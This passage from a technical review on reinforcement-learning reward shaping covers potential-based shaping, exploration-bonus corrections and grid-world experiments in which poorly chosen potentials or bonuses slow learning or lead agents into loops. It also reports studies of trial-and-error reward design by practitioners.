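Bonuses for exploring unfamiliar situations pose a similar problem, because they depend on everything the agent has already seen and can change the best policy. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) review two ways to correct them. Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) adds the bonuses during an episode and cancels them all at the end. Generalized reward matching (GRM) can cancel each bonus sooner. If the delay is 10 steps and γ is 0.99, subtracting 1/0.99¹⁰, or about 1.11,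 exactly cancels a bonus of 1 after discounting. Both methods require episodes that end and bonuses that don't depend on the agent's later actions.

Forbes and colleagues tested PBIM, GRM and PIES on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with extremely rare rewards. None did better than Random Network Distillation, an uncorrected novelty bonus. The agent needs the bonus to find any rewards in this game, so cancelling or phasing out the bonus can remove its help before the agent has benefited.

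Their own method, ADOPS, changes a bonus only when it would alter which action is best. Suppose the best action is worth 10 in task rewards and another is worth 8, and the best policy would also collect bonuses worth 3. The best action's total is then 13, which the second action would match with bonuses worth 5. If the second action's bonuses are worth 4, ADOPS doesn't change them, but if they are worth 6, it cuts them by slightly more than 1. It can also raise the bonus for an action that is best for the task but would otherwise have a lower total than another action.

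This allows bonuses that no potential can produce, because one action may keep a higher total bonus than another. This is consistent with the 1999 theorem because the correction depends on the values in the specific task. But the agent doesn't know those values, so it has to use its critic's estimates. As Bahrpeyma points out, the guarantee also assumes that training ends in a stable policy. ADOPS still outperformed the uncorrected bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the estimates were good enough to be useful there.

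A framework that Lidayan and colleagues published in 2025 instead treats what the agent has learned as part of the state. In Bahrpeyma's account, the potential can then depend on the agent's whole history, such as the number of rooms it has visited. If this potential only rises and has an upper limit, its increases eventually become too small to matter, and the return from the agent's policy gets arbitrarily close to the best possible in the original task. This is weaker than the 1999 guarantee, which preserves the best policy exactly and from the start.

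Bahrpeyma's August 2026 framework sorts methods by what they do to the original reward. The potential-based theorems apply directly only when the designer adds something to that reward. If a learned reward model or a program written by a language model replaces it, the designer needs a separate proof that the best policy is unchanged.

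## When shaping rewards mislead the learner

Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is best, but *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much the choice of potential matters. They pre-registered their main comparisons, fixing the conditions, measures and statistical tests before training began, so that they could not choose the most favorable comparison afterwards.

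### Straight-line distance and walking distance

In both tasks, an agent has to cross a 9×9 grid to the opposite corner within 324 steps. A line of wall or lava with a single gap blocks the way, and the layout changes every episode. Stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward. Reaching the goal gives a reward of up to 1, slightly less for slower runs. The agent, trained with PPO, has no memory and sees only a 7×7 or 5×5 patch of the grid.

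The researchers compared two potentials. The first is −d/D, where d is the straight-line distance to the goal and D is that distance at the start. The second is −b/B, where b is the number of moves on the shortest path around the obstacles and B is that number at the start. Both rise from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. A third reward, the progress bonus, adds reward for each move that reduces d but subtracts nothing for moves that increase it, so it is not potential-based.

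The study had 160 runs, with ten random seeds per condition. The table shows the area under the success curve, which is roughly the average success rate over all of training.

| Reward | Lava, 7×7 view | Lava, 5×5 view | Wall, 7×7 view | Wall, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
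| Progress bonus | 0.00 | – | 0.00 | – |

On the lava task, the shortest-path potential beat the straight-line one by 0.39 with the wider view and 0.34 with the narrower one. It also did better than no shaping, although with the wider view that difference was barely significant (p = 0.0499).

The straight-line potential was never significantly better than no shaping, and on the wall task with the narrower view it was significantly worse, by 0.12 (p = 0.002). This second result is the study's clearest evidence that a potential can preserve the best policy and still slow learning.

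Without shaping, the agent mostly failed on the lava task because it couldn't find the gap. With the wider view, 88 per cent of the episodes that ran out of time did so before the agent crossed the line of lava. Shaping with the straight-line potential rewards the agent for approaching the lava regardless of where the gap is, while the shortest-path potential leads it to the gap. In final tests with the wider view, 23 per cent of episodes with the straight-line potential ran out of time before the agent crossed, compared with 6 per cent with the shortest-path potential.

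The shortest-path potential relies on a full map, which the agent never sees, so some of its advantage may come from this extra information. The researchers found no evidence that shaping helps more when the agent sees less, although this explanation might lead one to expect it.

All 20 runs with the progress bonus failed. The agent can step back and forth between two cells. Each cycle takes six actions, including the turns, and gives a reward of up to 0.118. Repeating this forever is worth 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle went in circles for the same reason.

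### The reward for a single step

The guarantee concerns the discounted sum over an episode, but PPO learns from individual rewards and short stretches of experience. Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the shaping reward into two parts:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term measures progress. The second term applies on every step and is positive when the potential is negative, so at the start, where Φ = −1, an agent that turns on the spot receives 0.99 × (−1) + 1 = 0.01 per step.

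Without discounting, standing still for 324 steps earns 3.24, while an agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps earns only about 1.1 in shaping rewards and 0.94 from the task. With discounting, standing still is worth 0.96 and the shaping rewards on the way to the goal are worth 1, so the task reward makes reaching the goal clearly better. The best policy is therefore unchanged, even though standing still earns more without discounting.

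The other effect comes from the rule that the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends. Lava ends the episode, so stepping into it from state s earns a shaping reward of −Φ(s). Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gives 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most about 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to 1 whether the agent dies or succeeds, so dying has no overall advantage. But an agent that has not yet found the goal may learn first from the immediate bonus for stepping into lava.

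During the first 500,000 of 3 million training steps, 53.3 per cent of episodes with the straight-line potential and the wider view ended in lava, compared with 22.5 per cent without shaping. With the narrower view, the figures were 58.2 and 18.7 per cent. The shortest-path potential also rewards dying, but it led to fewer deaths than the straight-line potential (28.9 per cent with the wider view and 43.0 per cent with the narrower), probably because it steers the agent towards the gap. These death rates were not among the pre-registered comparisons. Agents with the progress bonus had the lowest rate, 7.7 per cent, because they stayed alive by going in circles.

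The researchers also tried lowering the potential by 0.118 in cells next to lava. This did not improve learning, and 56.3 per cent of early episodes still ended in lava. This is probably because, under the formula, lowering the potential beside the lava increases the bonus for stepping into the lava by the same amount. The gap, which is the only safe way through, is also next to lava, so the change makes it less attractive.

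Both effects depend on errors in the critic. Once the critic's estimate for every state is lower by exactly Φ(s), the potentials cancel, as in Wiewiora's result for Q-learning, and the actor receives the same signal as without shaping. So shaping can help or harm this kind of learner only while the critic has not fully accounted for the potential. An agent that sees a small patch of the grid often can't tell how far away the goal is, so its critic may never account for the potential exactly. (The researchers also normalised the rewards, which makes this cancellation approximate.)

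### Agents stuck in loops

On the wall task with the narrower view, 3 of the 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned. Those agents went in loops until time ran out. All 10 runs without shaping learned the task.

In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time had a higher undiscounted reward (2.51 to 2.77) than episodes that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14), so the reward for standing still seemed the likely cause. Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential everywhere except where episodes end, so that standing still brought a small penalty instead of a reward. Two of ten runs still never learned, and loops were about as common as before.

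They conclude that the reward for standing still can't be the whole explanation. But the shift may have replaced one cause of failure with another by reducing the reward for reaching the goal. The shortest path has 12 moves, so the cell beside the goal now has a potential of 1 − 1/12, and the last move has a shaping reward of −0.92. The task reward is 1 − 0.9 × steps/324, so the last move has a positive total reward only if the agent arrives in fewer than 30 steps. An untrained agent will often take longer. Half of the runs with the shifted potential were still succeeding in fewer than 5 per cent of training episodes after 500,000 steps.

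Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two other possible causes but did not test them. The critic may be unable to learn the shaped values from such a small view, or reward normalisation may give the shaping the wrong scale. The failures could also be partly due to chance. If shaping made no difference, a split as uneven as three failures against none would still occur about one time in five.

*RECREG* (2026) reports a grid world in which potential-based shaping disrupted learning. An automatically generated potential made one agent settle on a suboptimal policy and a Q-learning agent collapse to a safe policy that earned nothing. Cycle-based shaping helped both agents.

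### Choosing the constant in a potential

Adding a constant to a potential doesn't change which states it favours, but it can change which actions an agent repeats. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this through a Q-learner's first updates. If all estimates start at Q₀, trying an action raises its estimate only when

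r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q₀.

A greedy agent repeats actions whose estimates rise and avoids those whose estimates fall. Suppose γ = 0.95, Q₀ = 1 and the task reward is zero. A step that raises the potential from 0.20 to 0.24 has a shaping reward of 0.028. This is below the threshold of 0.05, so the estimate for that step falls and the agent avoids it, even though it leads in the right direction.

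Müller and Kudenko fix this by adding b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r to the shaping reward, where r is the usual reward per step. The designer does this by adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except those where an episode ends. In the example, b is 0.05, so the amount added to each of these potentials is −1. The shaping reward rises to 0.078, and the agent now repeats the step.

The constant matters even when the potential equals the true optimal values. In a 25×25 grid with such a potential, the agent learned quickly when its estimates started at 0, but did not learn within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. In other grid tests where only the goal gave a reward, the agent reached the best policy within 250,000 steps only when the shift matched its starting estimates.

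A large constant also creates large rewards where episodes end. With a task reward of −1 per step, γ = 0.95 and Q₀ = 0, the recommended constant is −20. The researchers set the potential to zero when time ran out, so the agent received a bonus of about 20. Some runs learned quickly, but others got stuck returning to a state where an earlier episode had run out of time.

DQN agents trained on two standard control tasks showed a similar contrast. In Mountain Car, where the car loses 1 per step until it reaches the top, the recommended shift of b = 1 worked best. In Cart Pole, where the agent earns 1 for each step it keeps a pole upright, every positive shift tested left performance close to zero. At γ = 0.99, a shift of 1 adds −100 to the potential, which gives a large bonus for ending the episode. That probably helps in Mountain Car, where ending the episode means success, and hurts in Cart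 Pole, where it usually means the pole has fallen.

The lava task can end in death or at the goal, so no constant suits it perfectly. Lowering the potential increases the immediate reward for dying, while raising it reduces the immediate reward for reaching the goal.

### When getting closer is the wrong move

Designers sometimes base a reward on distance to the goal without using the potential-based form. *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) studied a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −d for ending the episode at distance d from it. Reaching the goal earns the most reward, but the agent can get stuck wherever every small change to its policy leaves it further from the goal.

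In a maze with continuous movement, PPO learned to follow a corridor that ended near the goal, but it never reached the goal. Agents can also get stuck in tasks without walls. In one such task, the agent had to switch pixels on a 13×13 grid to match a pattern. Early on, switching a pixel at random usually made the match worse, so the agent learned to stop switching. An agent trained to build structures in Minecraft stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes.

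Their remedy, Sibling Rivalry, runs two episodes with the same start and goal. Each episode treats the other's end point as a place to avoid. If an episode doesn't reach the goal, its reward is

min[0, −(distance to the goal) + (distance to the other end point)].

If both episodes finish in the same dead end, 3 units from the goal, each gets a reward of −3. If one of them instead finishes 4 units from the goal and 5 from the dead end, its reward is 0, so the agent learns to leave the dead end even though this takes it further from the goal. To avoid reinforcing the dead end, the method also leaves the episode that ended closer to the goal out of the update, unless it reached the goal or the two end points were close together.

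PPO with Sibling Rivalry found the goal in all five runs of the maze and also learned the pixel and Minecraft tasks. However, the method needs complete episodes and control over where they start. In U-shaped mazes with long sides, it worked well only when the researchers carefully chose how close the two end points had to be.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that these failures could come from the distance measure or from the way the reward uses it. Their results suggest both matter. A potential based on straight-line distance didn't speed up learning, but most agents trained with it still learned. None learned when a progress bonus used the same distance.

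### When shaping saves data

Shaping can greatly reduce the amount of experience an agent needs. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) calculates this reduction for a chain of states whose size depends on two numbers, n₁ and n₂. If both are 20, learning from the task reward alone takes at least about a million samples on average. An exploration bonus reduces this to 840, and adding a learned shaping reward reduces it to at most 42.

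In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) explain how a rough guess at the values lets an agent ignore part of the task. They assume the true value of each state is at most β times the guess. Suppose the best action in a state is worth 10, and another action leads, with no immediate reward, to a state with a guessed value of 4. If β = 2, the second action can be worth at most 8. The agent can drop it after a few tries and never explore the states that only this action leads to. The researchers prove a bound on the lost reward whose main term depends on the number of states that remain after such eliminations, not the total number.

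In simulations, the guess helped a lot when the agent started in the middle of a long corridor, because the agent could ignore the half without the goal. It helped much less when the agent started at one end and could only go towards the goal. Very rough guesses slowed learning in corridors, where the agent has few other ways to reach the goal.

This evidence supports shaping only in a broad sense, because the algorithm uses the guess to scale its exploration bonuses and limit its value estimates rather than to add a potential-based reward. The researchers also made their guesses by distorting the true values. *Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* (2025) notes that the theory requires a sufficiently accurate guess in advance and looks for a way to learn one from data. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) proves that shaping learned from earlier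 data can also reduce how much long episodes slow learning, but only for actions that the learned values can rule out.

*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) offers a way to predict which tasks are easy. Its "effective horizon" measures how much experience an agent needs if it tries each action, continues at random and picks the action with the best average result. This is different from the 1/(1 − γ) horizon used earlier. In 104 of 155 standard tasks, the action with the best true average was always optimal. PPO solved 80 of those tasks and 15 of the other 51.

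On 77 shaped versions of grid tasks, the measure's predictions of how shaping would change the amount of data needed correlated modestly with the actual change (0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN). An older measure did better for DQN (0.70).

Average returns over whole episodes also can't fully explain why shaping helps. Without discounting, a shaping potential that is zero at the end of every episode changes the average return of every action in a given state by the same amount, so the best action is no easier to identify. The benefit must come from agents learning from shorter parts of episodes, as PPO and DQN do, or from potential that isn't zero when an episode reaches its time limit.

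In robot tasks, even a crude potential can help. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) used a small vision language model to label which of two images was closer to the goal, then learned a potential from the labels. In a button-pressing task, only 59 per cent of the labels were correct, but the agent still learned faster than with a reward designed by people. When the researchers added a similar learned score directly to the reward, it interfered with learning in three of the five main tasks.

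A further experiment replaced the model with answers of known accuracy in a door-opening task, using 20 runs per setting. Learning clearly improved once at least 60 per cent of the answers were right. But even when every answer was wrong, the agent eventually did better than without shaping. Some of the benefit may therefore come from more varied exploration rather than useful guidance.

*Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (2021) shows that rewards for subgoals can greatly reduce the computation needed to learn to reach a goal when there are several routes, but the agent may not find the shortest one.

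### Rewards tuned by trial and error

Gupta and colleagues remark that practitioners seldom use potential-based shaping and usually handcraft their rewards. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They also asked whether this process produces rewards that suit only one learning algorithm, a problem they call overfitting.

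The test task is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. On each step, it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

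Booth and colleagues trained Q-learners on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' scores. The rankings at discount factors of γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. In a test of 107 reward functions, the rankings from PPO and DDQN had a correlation of −0.04. The highest correlation between any two algorithms was 0.25, for PPO and A2C. Random variation between runs also lowers these correlations, so they may exaggerate how much the rankings depend on the discount factor and the algorithm.

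With one reward function, DDQN's total score over training was 232,055, while A2C's was only 107. The researchers had picked this example for its large gap. When they repeated the test 30 times, the gap was smaller but still large, with DDQN averaging about 139,000 and A2C about 15,000.

In a user study, 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, mostly graduate students, had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. All the available algorithms could learn from the plain task score, but 97 per cent of participants added shaping. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts, 15 had overfitted, meaning that a reward they had rejected did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. However, the threshold for "clearly better" was low, at 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes, or four extra steps without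 hunger per episode.

Fifty-three per cent of the participants submitted a reward function whose best policy was wrong in at least some layouts. One participant gave the agent 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 per step without risking the −1, even though the ranking of the four states looks sensible.

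Booth and colleagues found that 83 per cent of participants chose rewards by ranking how good each state seemed, while only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time. Potential-based shaping protects against the mistake of ignoring this accumulation, because its extra rewards cancel over an episode. But a designer who relies on that guarantee can make the opposite mistake of overlooking the immediate reward for a single step, such as a step into lava.

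The study covers only one simple task, but its results also cast doubt on comparisons between algorithms. If researchers tuned the reward while using one algorithm, another may do worse only because the reward doesn't suit it. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one that specifies the task and one that can be adjusted to help a particular algorithm learn. Khabibullaev and Dandekar took a similar approach, using shaping only during training and judging every agent by its success at the task. But they used the same PPO settings throughout, so their ranking of the potentials may not hold for other algorithms.
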